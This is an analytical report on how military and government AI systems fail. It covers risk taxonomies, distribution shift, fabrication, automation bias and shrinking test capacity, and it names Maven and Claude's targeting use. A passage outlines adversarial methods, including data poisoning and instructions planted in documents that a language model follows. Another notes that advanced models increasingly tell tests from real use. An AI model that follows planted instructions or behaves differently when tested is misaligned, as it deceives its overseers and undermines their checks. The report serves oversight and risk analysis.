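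The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) covers only part of what armed forces do with AI. It excludes autonomous cyber systems and unarmed, uncrewed platforms. Software that only recommends targets to an officer is probably not covered either, because the officer makes the attack. Yet an officer who approves a bad recommendation can kill the same people as a weapon that selects the wrong target by itself.

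In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine describes the risks of relying exclusively on AI as "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for ethical guidelines. At least in the passages Bloomberg quotes, it thus treats reliance on AI as an ethical problem. Ethical guidelines can settle who is responsible for a strike, but a commander also needs to know how often the system is wrong and whether his staff could still pick targets without it.

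Directive 3000.09 was still in force in June 2026 but was due to be replaced. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (AP, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memo on 5 June that speeds up military use of AI and requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists four pillars of the new policy. One of them, "assurance", means that AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and safe from unauthorised interference. This covers both accidents and attacks, much as the old definition of failure does.

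Seven weeks later, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued that the definitions needed an update, while people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the new text. Most of the public argument is about how much human judgment a weapon needs, and the glossary entry for "failure" gets little attention. That entry is among the better classifications in any of these documents, and it could easily be lost in a rewrite.

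### Britain's lists of AI risks

British officials tend to list risks by subject. The UK Government's 2023 assessment of generative AI groups them into digital, political and physical domains, then describes six types of risk that could become significant by 2025. Five mainly concern attackers, propagandists or the opportunities AI gives them: cyber attacks, digital vulnerabilities, loss of trust in information, political influence, and instructions for weapons. Most accidents fall under the sixth, "insecure use and misuse".

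This type is broad, though the assessment describes it in three sentences. It includes data leaks, discriminatory systems, and human decisions that go wrong because of opaque algorithms. Officials warn that inappropriate use by a large organisation could have unintended consequences and set off cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next. They add that critical functions may come to over-rely on a small number of opaque and potentially fragile suppliers. All three causes of the power cut therefore fit somewhere in the assessment, except that a demand forecast usually isn't generative AI.

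The labels "misuse" and "inappropriate use" are misleading because they suggest that somebody used the system wrongly, when the control room used its forecast exactly as the supplier intended. An organisation that follows the manual could reasonably conclude that the warning about cascading failures does not apply to it.

Outside the six types, officials wrote that there would "almost certainly" be unanticipated risks, including some that result from the unpredictability of AI systems. On the probability yardstick, "almost certainly" means a chance of at least 95%. They could be this confident because the claim is so general that a single surprise of any size would make it true. A grid operator could learn from it to keep something in reserve, but not what to keep. The forecast that physical risks would "likely" rise is a little more useful because it explains how. As organisations put generative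 AI into infrastructure without adequate controls, they may introduce new ways for that infrastructure to fail or be attacked.

The assessment also uses "threat" inconsistently. It defines a threat as malicious, but a few paragraphs later officials write that generative AI allows almost anyone "to pose a threat through malicious use, misuse or mishap", and a mishap involves no malice. The inconsistency is small, but it shows how easily officials extend the language of attacks to accidents, even in a document that defines its terms.

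Two years later the UK Government gave AI a chapter of its own in the Chronic Risks Analysis. The chapter takes up four pages, starting on page 40, and focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, though officials note that many of the risks apply more broadly. It contains these risks:

| Risk | How the harm comes about | Needs an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or harmful output | Training data carry biases about race, gender, ability or class, and a narrow group of developers may add their own | No |
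| Data poisoning | Someone inserts harmful data to skew the results | Yes |
| Privacy and copyright | Developers train models on personal data and other people's work | No |
| Disinformation | AI makes false content more convincing, and trust in government and media falls | Mostly |
| Crime and weapons | AI helps with hacking, fraud, child abuse images and possibly bioweapons, and less skilled people can do more | Yes |
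| Lost jobs | Businesses automate mental work, and income tax revenue may fall | No |
| Inequality | Some people and countries have less access to AI than others | No |
| Energy use | AI consumes more electricity | No |
| Concentrated power | A few technology companies own most of the leading tools | No |
| Arms race | Countries compete for advantage and find it harder to agree on rules | Rival states |

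About half of these can happen without an attacker, so officials were not thinking only of enemies. But the accidents they had in mind are unfairness and economic disruption. Biased output is the only entry about an AI system getting something wrong, and it doesn't cover the demand forecast, which was equally wrong about everybody. The chapter has no entry for an AI system that stops working, or for people who follow one when they shouldn't.

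Officials present loss of skill as a possible benefit, writing that some jobs may become "more accessible through deskilling of positions by AI". A power grid, for example, could hire people who have never learned to forecast. The chapter does not mention that these workers may be less able to respond when the AI's forecast is wrong.

The chapter ends with a diagram that links AI to other risks. The only acute risks in it, meaning events that need an emergency response, are a cyber attack and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The diagram doesn't include a power cut caused by AI, which would also be acute.

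Seven pages earlier, in the chapter on reliance on digital platforms, the UK Government writes that modern infrastructure, "ranging from power grids to traffic systems", is deeply reliant on digital platforms, and that disruption can lead to catastrophic failures. This is the clearest statement about dependence in the parts of the analysis that deal with technology. It is an odd fit for the chapter, which defines digital platforms as online infrastructure where users interact, such as marketplaces and social media, and is mostly about shopping, fraud and people without internet access. The examples of mitigation include the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for using AI more widely, though it is hard to see how using more AI reduces reliance on digital systems.

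A third chapter covers the dominance of a few technology companies, which officials say creates "dependency risks". The Chronic Risks Analysis therefore covers the model, the grid and the supplier involved in the power cut in separate chapters, and it omits the control room's misplaced trust.

### Failures that begin with the users

Government Communications' hidden-risks toolkit of June 2025 starts with people using AI at work. It argues that most harm will probably come from ordinary decisions that seem sensible at the time. It compares this with aviation, where it attributes 60 to 80% of accidents to less visible problems such as poor maintenance and miscommunication. Because AI has a short history of accidents, Government Communications invented short stories about office workers and asked what could go wrong in each.

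In one story, a manager, Robert, cuts his team because he assumes that AI assistants will do much of the work. He doesn't know the work well enough to see which parts need experience or personal contacts, and his staff are afraid to tell him. In another, an analyst, Nithya, copies AI-written research into a briefing because her deadline leaves too little time to check it properly, and colleagues cite the errors before anyone notices them. Neither acts maliciously or does anything very unusual.

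From such stories, and from research on human behaviour, they derived six categories of risk:

1. Quality assurance: people use inaccurate or mediocre output in their work.
2. Task-tool mismatch: people use a tool for something it wasn't designed for or does badly.
3. Perceptions, emotions and signalling: staff or the public react badly to the arrival of AI, for example because they fear for their jobs.
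4. Workflow and organisational challenges: AI changes how people work, and the change goes wrong.
5. Ethics: the use of AI breaks legal rights, ethical standards or the organisation's own rules.
6. Human connection and technological overreliance: an organisation replaces people with technology where it needed the people.

The power cut fits several of these categories. Using the model at −21 °C is a task-tool mismatch, and accepting its forecast without a proper check is a quality assurance problem. The shrunken forecasting team belongs under workflow, which covers whether a tool could create dependence or erode skills that humans need to keep. The recommended safeguards are documenting critical skills and making contingency plans for working without the AI tool. This is the only one of the six schemes that directly addresses dependence as it existed before the accident.

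Even here, the examples of a tool becoming unavailable are a rise in its price and an attack on it. An ordinary outage at the supplier, which happens without anyone intending harm, would need the same contingency plan.

The paper questions human review as a safeguard because people may lack the time, expertise or authority to challenge a machine. It cites research on judges who received algorithmic bail recommendations, in which 90% of the judges' overrides introduced more bias. This is a reason not to assume that the engineer's estimate should always prevail over the model's. Hers was better on one very cold night, but the control room would need a record of many nights to know when to believe her.

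The toolkit is limited because its users assess one organisation at a time. These users are teams that introduce AI tools, mainly office tools that write text. Working groups at the grid company and at neighbouring companies could each go through all six categories carefully and pass without asking what the others had bought.

### What a single category leaves out

Officials have good reasons to give each event only one category. This makes one team responsible for each case and prevents double counting. If an energy ministry counted one power cut under three categories, its total would be too high by two.

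The category also affects what gets fixed. If the ministry files the event as a model failure, the supplier retrains the model on colder nights and the ministry closes the case. But the control room still accepts whatever the model forecasts, and the neighbouring grids still use the same supplier, so an unusual heatwave could leave them all short again. If the ministry files it as operator error instead, the staff get training, but nobody fixes the model. The shared supplier is the easiest cause to miss because it does harm only when neighbouring grids are in trouble at the same time, and an investigator who looks at one company has no reason to check for that.

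A category for events also leaves out what happened long before them. Much like the triage office, the grid company came to depend on its model because it lost its experts over several years, and nobody reports a forecaster's retirement as an incident.

Inconsistent wording makes the schemes even harder to combine. DHS officials use "over-reliance", paired with "under-reliance", to mean trusting a system too much. In the UK Government's 2023 assessment, the word means needing fragile suppliers, which is closer to dependence. In the toolkit's sixth category, it means choosing a technical solution where a person would do better, such as a chatbot instead of a call centre. A researcher who counted uses of "overreliance" across government documents would therefore be combining three different meanings.

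One solution is to count each failure under a single main category and attach a list of contributing causes, like the one in Directive 3000.09. British officials already have some of the tools for this. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it, partly to decide which risks deserve "causal mapping", which means tracing how one thing leads to another. If departments also recorded their suppliers, a shared log could show that several departments depend on the same supplier.

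The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis suggests a workshop exercise in which organisations pick several chronic risks and write short scenarios that combine them. A group that picked AI, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of technology companies might well come up with the power cut. In the worked example, which combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages, firms can't hire enough people to defend themselves against AI-designed ransomware. This scenario is sensible, but it again involves an attacker.

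The table shows the closest match in each scheme for each of the four types of failure that the triage office could suffer, though some of the matches are loose.

| Scheme | Wrong output in untested conditions | Wrong output that people accept | AI agent exceeds its instructions | Loss of a shared service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US homeland security | Brittleness | Over-reliance | Autonomy | Supply chain problems, on a broad reading |
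| Department of Energy | Unintentional failure modes | Unintentional failure modes, if these include users' mistakes | Unintentional failure modes | Supply chain compromise, but only after tampering |
| Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | Unanticipated situations | Human error; human-machine interaction failures | Malfunctions | Degraded communications, at a stretch |
| UK Government, generative AI, 2023 | Unpredictable systems | Compromised human decisions | Unpredictable systems | Over-reliance on fragile suppliers |
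| UK Government, AI chapter, 2025 | Biased output only | None | None | None; another chapter covers dominant companies |
| Government Communications, 2025 | Task-tool mismatch | Quality assurance | None | Workflow: plans for working without AI |

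## Wrong output in conditions the system was not tested for

The model that forecast electricity demand failed at −21 °C because the temperature was outside the range its developers had tested. Failures of this kind are hard to notice because the system keeps producing answers in the same format and at the same speed.

### From a passed test to a failure in use

Developers build most image-recognition systems from examples, such as drone pictures in which people have labelled the vehicles. They train the system on most of the pictures and keep the rest for a test. If the system labels 95% of the test pictures correctly, they can expect about the same accuracy on similar pictures later. But the test pictures usually come from the same drones, over the same country, in the same months as the training pictures, so the test can't show how accurate the system will be over a different country or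 in a different season.

"Distribution shift" is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. It causes errors because a system learns whatever features separate the labelled groups in its training data, even if those features have little to do with the objects themselves. For example, if every tank in the training pictures was a dark shape on pale sand, the system may rely on the contrast between the tank and its background. Over a forest, the system still relies on contrast, which no longer distinguishes a tank from a patch of shade.

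The US military had this problem with Maven, its main AI system for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, describes the case in a paper on military AI. Maven's image recognition was at first trained only on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and Americans used Maven to follow the movement of refugees, they found it would not be useful. As with the demand forecast, the code had no bug to fix, so they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The group's source is a podcast interview, and it gives no accuracy figures from before or after the fix.

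### Why the stated confidence stays high

Systems often do not report low confidence when they process something unfamiliar, because of the way many of them calculate confidence.

Suppose a system classifies pictures of vehicles as missile launchers, lorries or tractors. It gives each picture a raw score for each category, say 7, 3 and 1. To turn the scores into percentages, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The percentage for "launcher" is e⁷ / (e⁷ + e³ + e¹) = 1,096.6 / 1,119.4, or 98%.

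Now the drone photographs a mobile crane. The system has no category for cranes, but the crane's long arm produces much the same scores as a launcher, so the screen shows "launcher, 98%". The percentages for launcher, lorry and tractor must add up to 100, so the system cannot report that the object is something else. The 98% means that the picture resembles a launcher far more than a lorry or a tractor. An officer will probably read it as a 98% chance that there is a launcher in the field.

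Developers can check whether pictures scored at 98% really show launchers 98% of the time, and adjust the scores if they don't. As with the accuracy test, the result holds only for pictures like those in the test. Developers can also add software that looks for unfamiliar inputs. This helps, but Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that neither operators nor current systems can consistently spot the errors these inputs cause in real time.

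### Fabricated output

Language models fail similarly when they write about subjects they have little information on. A model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. If its training data or the documents supplied to it contain the answer, the likely words are often the right ones. If they don't, the model can still produce a plausible continuation, such as a made-up ship's name or date, which researchers call hallucination or fabrication. In a crisis, the relevant facts are largely new and were not in any model's training data.

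*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites results from HalluLens, a test in which leading models fabricated answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions and invented details about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time. These rates are hard to apply to office work, since staff officers seldom ask about things that don't exist. The paper also doesn't name the models, and newer ones may do better.

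The width of the range is more useful than either end because it shows how poorly one good result predicts performance on the next task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same unevenness in leading systems, which answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image. An officer who has watched a model solve a hard equation might reasonably but mistakenly trust it to count the aircraft on a runway.

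In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a website that would give all three million of its military and civilian staff access to commercial language models (Breaking Defense, 2025). Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, has described loading source papers into a model and having it draft a mandatory report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Fortune, 2026). Supplying the papers makes fabrication less likely but doesn't rule it out, so somebody has to check the draft's figures against them. If the five hours don't include that check, an invented number could reach Congress, and later analysts could cite it as official.

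### Why war and crisis bring unfamiliar conditions

Developers train AI systems on records of past events, and armed forces collect most of their records in peacetime. A navy may have ten years of radar tracks of ferries and fishing boats but none of an attack by its rival's newest missile. It can simulate the attack, but the training data then depend on a guess about how the missile will fly.

War changes how civilians behave. Airlines reroute flights, merchant ships switch off their tracking signals, and families leave in long columns of vehicles. Bombing changes what a town looks like from above, so an army's own operations can make the images used to train its systems out of date.

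Opponents deliberately change their behaviour to avoid detection. An army that keeps losing launchers to image recognition will hide them, repaint them or move them at night, so a detection rate measured in the first week of a war may not hold in the fourth. The United States had time to photograph Ukraine and retrain Maven because it was not itself fighting there. There would be no time to do this in a three-day standoff over an island.

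The system can also change while the conditions stay the same. Kane and Chaudhry point out that suppliers update generative models every few months, so the results of a single test soon apply only to a version no longer in use. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to repeat the tests.

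### The arithmetic of rare threats

When threats are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even before conditions change. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are threats. Its detector finds 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. Then the people the agency monitors start using new code words, and the detector finds only 70% of the threats and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages.

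| | Tested conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 95 | 70 |
| Threats missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 19,998 |
| Alarms that are genuine | 1 in 106 | 1 in 287 |
| Messages sorted correctly | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Even when the detector works as tested, more than 99% of its alarms are false because it screens so many harmless messages. It is still useful, since analysts have to read about 10,000 messages instead of a million.

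After the change, the share of messages sorted correctly falls by one percentage point, but the number of missed threats rises sixfold. A manager who watched only overall accuracy would see little reason to worry. A detector that never raised an alarm would look best by that measure, because it would be right 99.99% of the time.

The extra false alarms also do harm. If an alarm takes five minutes to check, the original 10,094 alarms take about 840 hours, and the 20,068 alarms after the change take about 1,670. An agency with staff for 840 hours can check only about half of the new alarms. Unless it has a good way of choosing which half, it finds about 35 threats, down from 95 before the change.

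### When an adversary causes the error

An enemy who understands how these systems fail can try to produce the same errors deliberately. The methods fall into four broad groups:

- Corrupted training data: someone alters the examples before training, and the finished system makes the same mistake again and again.
- Misleading inputs: someone makes a small change to an object or signal that causes the system to misclassify it.
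- Planted instructions: someone puts text into a document that a language model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the user.
- Decoys: someone builds a false target. Decoys can fool people as well, and armies used them long before AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of researchers who put tape on a stop sign and caused an image-recognition system to read it as a speed limit sign. A human driver would probably still have stopped, which is a good reason to have people check the original images. Such checks can catch many of these errors, but people mostly look at what the system has flagged, and an enemy usually wants to avoid being flagged.

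Using AI for defence also gives attackers a new target, so an agency that buys AI to watch its network has to protect the AI too. *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), by the congressional auditor GAO, reports that generative AI can enlarge the "attack surface", meaning the number of places where an intruder might get in.

The Pentagon must protect the data that its Advana platform collects from 437 systems to support decisions. The department's inspector general found that the office in charge had failed to implement several required controls on the connections to those systems, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. If the figures went wrong, the missing controls would make tampering harder to rule out, though they are not evidence that anyone has tampered with the data.

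### Telling an accident from an attack

From the operator's seat, deliberate and accidental errors can be identical:

| What the operator sees | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian lorries labelled as military | The training pictures contained few lorries of that type | Someone changed the labels |
| A launcher that the system missed | Unusual light | Someone altered its appearance to mislead the software |
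| A summary that omits the key report | The model handled a long file badly | The file contained a planted instruction |
| A strike on an empty field | The system misread farm machinery | The enemy set up a decoy |

In all of these cases, the system can produce wrong output without a malfunction that would set off an alert. A system trained on corrupted data works exactly as its training shaped it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes, so neither the operator nor the software can detect the problem in real time.

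If accidents and attacks are equally likely to produce an error, seeing it gives officers no evidence about its cause. Officers who believe from experience that 1 in 20 failures of this kind is hostile should keep that estimate after seeing the error. During a standoff, the same officers might start from 1 in 2, and the error should not change that estimate either. They could easily mistake it for confirmation of their suspicion.

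Investigators have to look elsewhere for useful evidence. They can check who had access to the training data, run the same picture through an older version of the model, and ask whether allies saw the same error. These checks may take weeks and require somebody to have saved the data, but a government may have to decide on its response within hours.

If a government treats an accident as an attack, it may retaliate against a country that did nothing, and it leaves the faulty model in service. If it treats an attack as an accident, its engineers may retrain the model on the same corrupted data while the intruder keeps his access. A ministry embarrassed by its own software has a political reason to blame an enemy, and a real attacker can point to the long record of AI systems failing by themselves to deny responsibility.

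The first steps are the same either way, as with the power cut. Operators stop relying on the output, save the records and do the task by another method if they still have one.

### Test results and audits

The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The evaluations sensibly compared the machine with people, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms. As with the million messages, the balance between the two can matter more than the total. Nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap between Maven and the analysts has changed since.

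Use of the software has since grown a great deal. Kane and Chaudhry write that in the first 24 hours of the 2026 American campaign against Iran, US commanders used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The software has changed since 2024, and identifying an object is only one step towards a strike, so the 60% figure does not show that thousands of these strikes hit the wrong target. Kane and Chaudhry, who argue for much more testing, acknowledge that the deadliest known mistake, a strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, seems so far to have come from outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, with no single AI error behind it.

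Two official reviews might answer some of these questions, but both are classified. One is the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (February 2026), by the Pentagon's inspector general (Department of War OIG). It concerns the agency that analyses satellite imagery, and its only recommendation is also classified and remains open. The other, from 2023, covers the language technology that defence intelligence agencies use, the nearest real equivalent to the hypothetical triage office's system. In June 2026, the inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* announced a check on whether officials had acted on the open recommendations from both.

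More test results will probably be secret. In the hearing transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Representative Andy Ogles said that President Trump had ordered a classified process for benchmarking what AI can do in cyber operations. Some secrecy makes sense, since an enemy could use a table of Maven's accuracy by terrain to decide where to hide. Publishing the number of systems tested independently would reveal much less.

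Public evidence on the capacity to test is better. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks whether weapons work as intended before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large staff cuts there. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then recovered to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit conducted from January to June 2026 using staffing records and interviews with officials, lists posts that add up to only 89 before the cut. Even after that recovery, the office has lost between about half and two thirds of its civilian posts, depending on the starting figure.

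The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for harmless reasons such as completed tests and cancelled programmes. In February 2026, it oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 active projects on a fast-track route for new weapons. The office lost its directorate for emerging technologies but gained units for cyber and space. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes to assess, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls.

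This audit concerns weapons in general, and Defense News notes that it found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. Hegseth's memo projected that the cuts would save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. In November 2025, he said a wider overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Delivering a weapon two years late can also lead to deaths, which is an argument for accepting more acquisition risk. The argument is weaker for a system that fails without warning, because soldiers have to deal in battle with any fault that testers don't find in time.

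The office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI is also short of staff. It had filled three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which reports on a GAO audit from October. The council where different parts of the military share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

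Some of this predates the present administration. In November 2024 the Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General found that two of the documents defining the role of the Pentagon's AI office were still drafts, which left the AI office's responsibilities unclear.

The Pentagon has done better at writing test guidance than at staffing. In February 2025 its research and engineering office issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, and DOT&E had prepared a separate manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Congress has authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to decide who is accountable for oversight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the deadlines for all three had passed by August 2026 and none existed.

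### How far testing, monitoring and fallback help

People who favour rapid adoption can reply that no source of information is perfect. The human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps were wrong 16% of the time, and armed forces have always coped with fallible equipment by testing it, monitoring it and keeping backups. Maven's trouble in Ukraine partly supports this argument, since people noticed the problem and knew how to fix it.

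Testers can't cover every condition a system might meet. Five kinds of terrain, four seasons, three levels of light and ten types of vehicle make 600 combinations. With 100 pictures of each, testers need 60,000 labelled pictures before they consider camouflage or jamming, and they have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office's director writes that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible", and that simulations can fill part of the gap if testers keep checking them against physical tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for the most advanced models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be of how a model will behave in use.

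Testers can record which conditions they have tried, which takes less work than testing every combination and needs no research breakthrough. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants suppliers to document their training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses before the military signs a contract. An officer who knew that nobody had tested a system in snow would know to distrust a 98% confidence score when it was snowing.

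Monitoring catches some changes more easily than others. The triage office receives 30,000 messages a day, so the million messages would take about 33 days to arrive. When the code words changed, alarms would rise from about 300 a day to 600, and staff would ask why. But if only the detection rate fell, from 95% to 70%, staff would not notice the difference, because there would be just 25 fewer alarms over those 33 days, less than one a day.

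The random draw of 300 unflagged messages a day is also unlikely to reveal the problem, because over 33 days it would have only about a one in four chance of including any of the 30 missed threats. Inserting fake threats into the traffic works better. Out of 40 fakes, the detector should find about 38 when it works as tested and about 28 after the change, a difference large enough to notice. However, testers have to write the fakes, and they may not think of the new code words.

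The November GAO report is the most direct official treatment of fallback. GAO reviewed literature, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a meeting of experts over several days. It offers 16 policy options for AI in cyber security, including more environments for testing AI, checks on its output before and during deployment, and human authorisation for consequential actions. Another option is a "deterministic" fallback for critical functions, which follows strict rules and behaves predictably. GAO's definition of a fallback includes manual procedures and covers both outages and wrong output, meaning results that don't fit the system's intended use.

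GAO lists these options without claiming to have measured how well they work. The experts also told GAO that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's capabilities in attack or defence, so agencies have no agreed standard for checking their AI security tools. A fallback also helps only if people know when to switch to it, and a confident wrong answer, unlike an outage, gives them no reason to switch.

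Rule-based systems are predictable, but they can also be unsafe. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries, which follow fixed rules and had been tested for decades, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite a later official inquiry, which found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, operators had no way to question the sensor data. Engineers can trace a rule-based error afterwards, which makes it easier to correct and to distinguish from an attack. But a rule-based fallback built on the same assumptions as the AI will fail in the same conditions.

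All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, now use Maven. It has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, quoted in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Those systems would be the obvious alternative to Maven, but if the Pentagon has switched them off, a commander who doubts Maven has little to compare it with except his own staff's reading of the original images. At 1,000 targets a day, the staff may not have time to look at many of those images.

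## Wrong output that people accept

When staff have no time to compare a list of targets with the original images, whoever signs the list is relying on the software. Official documents still often present human review as the safeguard against wrong output. The US intelligence agencies, whose 2026 assessment mentions AI in targeting, say it is essential that humans stay in control. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), which advises NATO countries on air power, recommends "human-in-the-loop oversight" in its handbook on AI. It does so partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. But human reviewers are themselves subject to this bias, so adding them doesn't remove it.

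### What review catches

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 assessments a week, 50 of them wrong, and people review them all. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors would let 10 through, while reviewers who mostly defer to the system and catch 30% would let 35 through. In both cases a person has signed off every assessment, so the paperwork is identical.

A second reviewer who also caught 80% would cut the 10 errors to 2, but only if she checked independently. If she saw the first signature and assumed the work was done, all 10 would still pass.

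Reviewers can miss more errors after a system becomes more accurate. Suppose the supplier cuts the number of errors from 50 to 20. The reviewers now see so few mistakes that they relax, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 30%. They miss 14 errors, up from 10. There is some evidence that people do relax like this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

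Strict reviewers may also reject correct assessments. If they reject 10% of the 950 correct ones, they discard 95 good assessments to stop 40 bad ones. In an office that warns of attacks, some of those 95 could be warnings.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a reader in the triage office raises the alarm over a harmless message because the system ranked it first. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when the reader never opens an urgent message that the system ranked last.

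Human review is much weaker against omissions than against wrong output. The reviewer in the example sees all 50 wrong assessments and has a chance to spot the errors, but she never sees an assessment that the system failed to produce. A rule that a human must approve every strike has the same gap, because it gives nobody a reason to look for the missile launcher that the software missed.

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people choose their own judgement over a system's advice even when the evidence favours the system. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, the system was wrong and people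 let it act. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the Patriot deaths partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Telling operators to trust the machine less might have saved the aircrews in 2003, but it would not have helped the passengers in 1988. Operators need to know when their system is reliable, and in both cases they had very little time to judge that.

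### Why reviewers miss errors

The simplest reason people accept wrong output is that they lack the time to check it. If checking one target properly takes half an hour, checking 1,000 in a day takes 500 hours, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Twenty people on twelve-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes per target and no time for anything else. Twenty is a realistic team size. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with twenty people, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed over 2,000 support staff. The smaller team also had about 99% fewer people who might notice a mistake.

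Speed also changes what the remaining people do. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe officers shifting from making decisions to supervising. The system filters and ranks the information, and the officer chooses from what is left. A commander offered three strikes in order of merit will probably compare them, and may not think of waiting a day. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, also warn that the way options are framed can undermine careful judgement. Annett and Giordano call the cognitive effects "measurable" but give no measurements, so their essay is more useful as a description of the problem than as evidence of its size.

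Reviewing many assessments wears people down even when they have enough time. If a reviewer reads 20 assessments a day and one in 20 is wrong, she encounters an average of one error a day. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, she encounters one about every ten working weeks. By then she has approved nearly a thousand correct assessments in a row, and it takes unusual discipline to read the next one as if it might be wrong.

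A junior analyst's draft often gets vague or clumsy where she doesn't understand something, which shows her supervisor where to ask questions. A language model's fabrications lack this clue because they read as smoothly as the rest of its text. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude drafts legal justifications for individual strikes in Maven. A military lawyer can check a justification's reasoning by reading it, but that won't reveal whether a building it describes as a barracks is still one. If it isn't, the strike may be unlawful even though the reasoning is sound.

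Lost practice is slower and harder to reverse. The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 a team led by Krzysztof Budzyń published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

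If the same thing happens to intelligence analysts, review will get worse even if nobody trusts AI more than before. The grid engineer could challenge the demand forecast because she had spent years making forecasts by hand. Her successor, who has only approved the model's forecasts, would have nothing to compare them with.

### Two experiments with aircraft

Few experiments have tested how soldiers use AI advice, and the two main ones share a design. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of the real rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether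 the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

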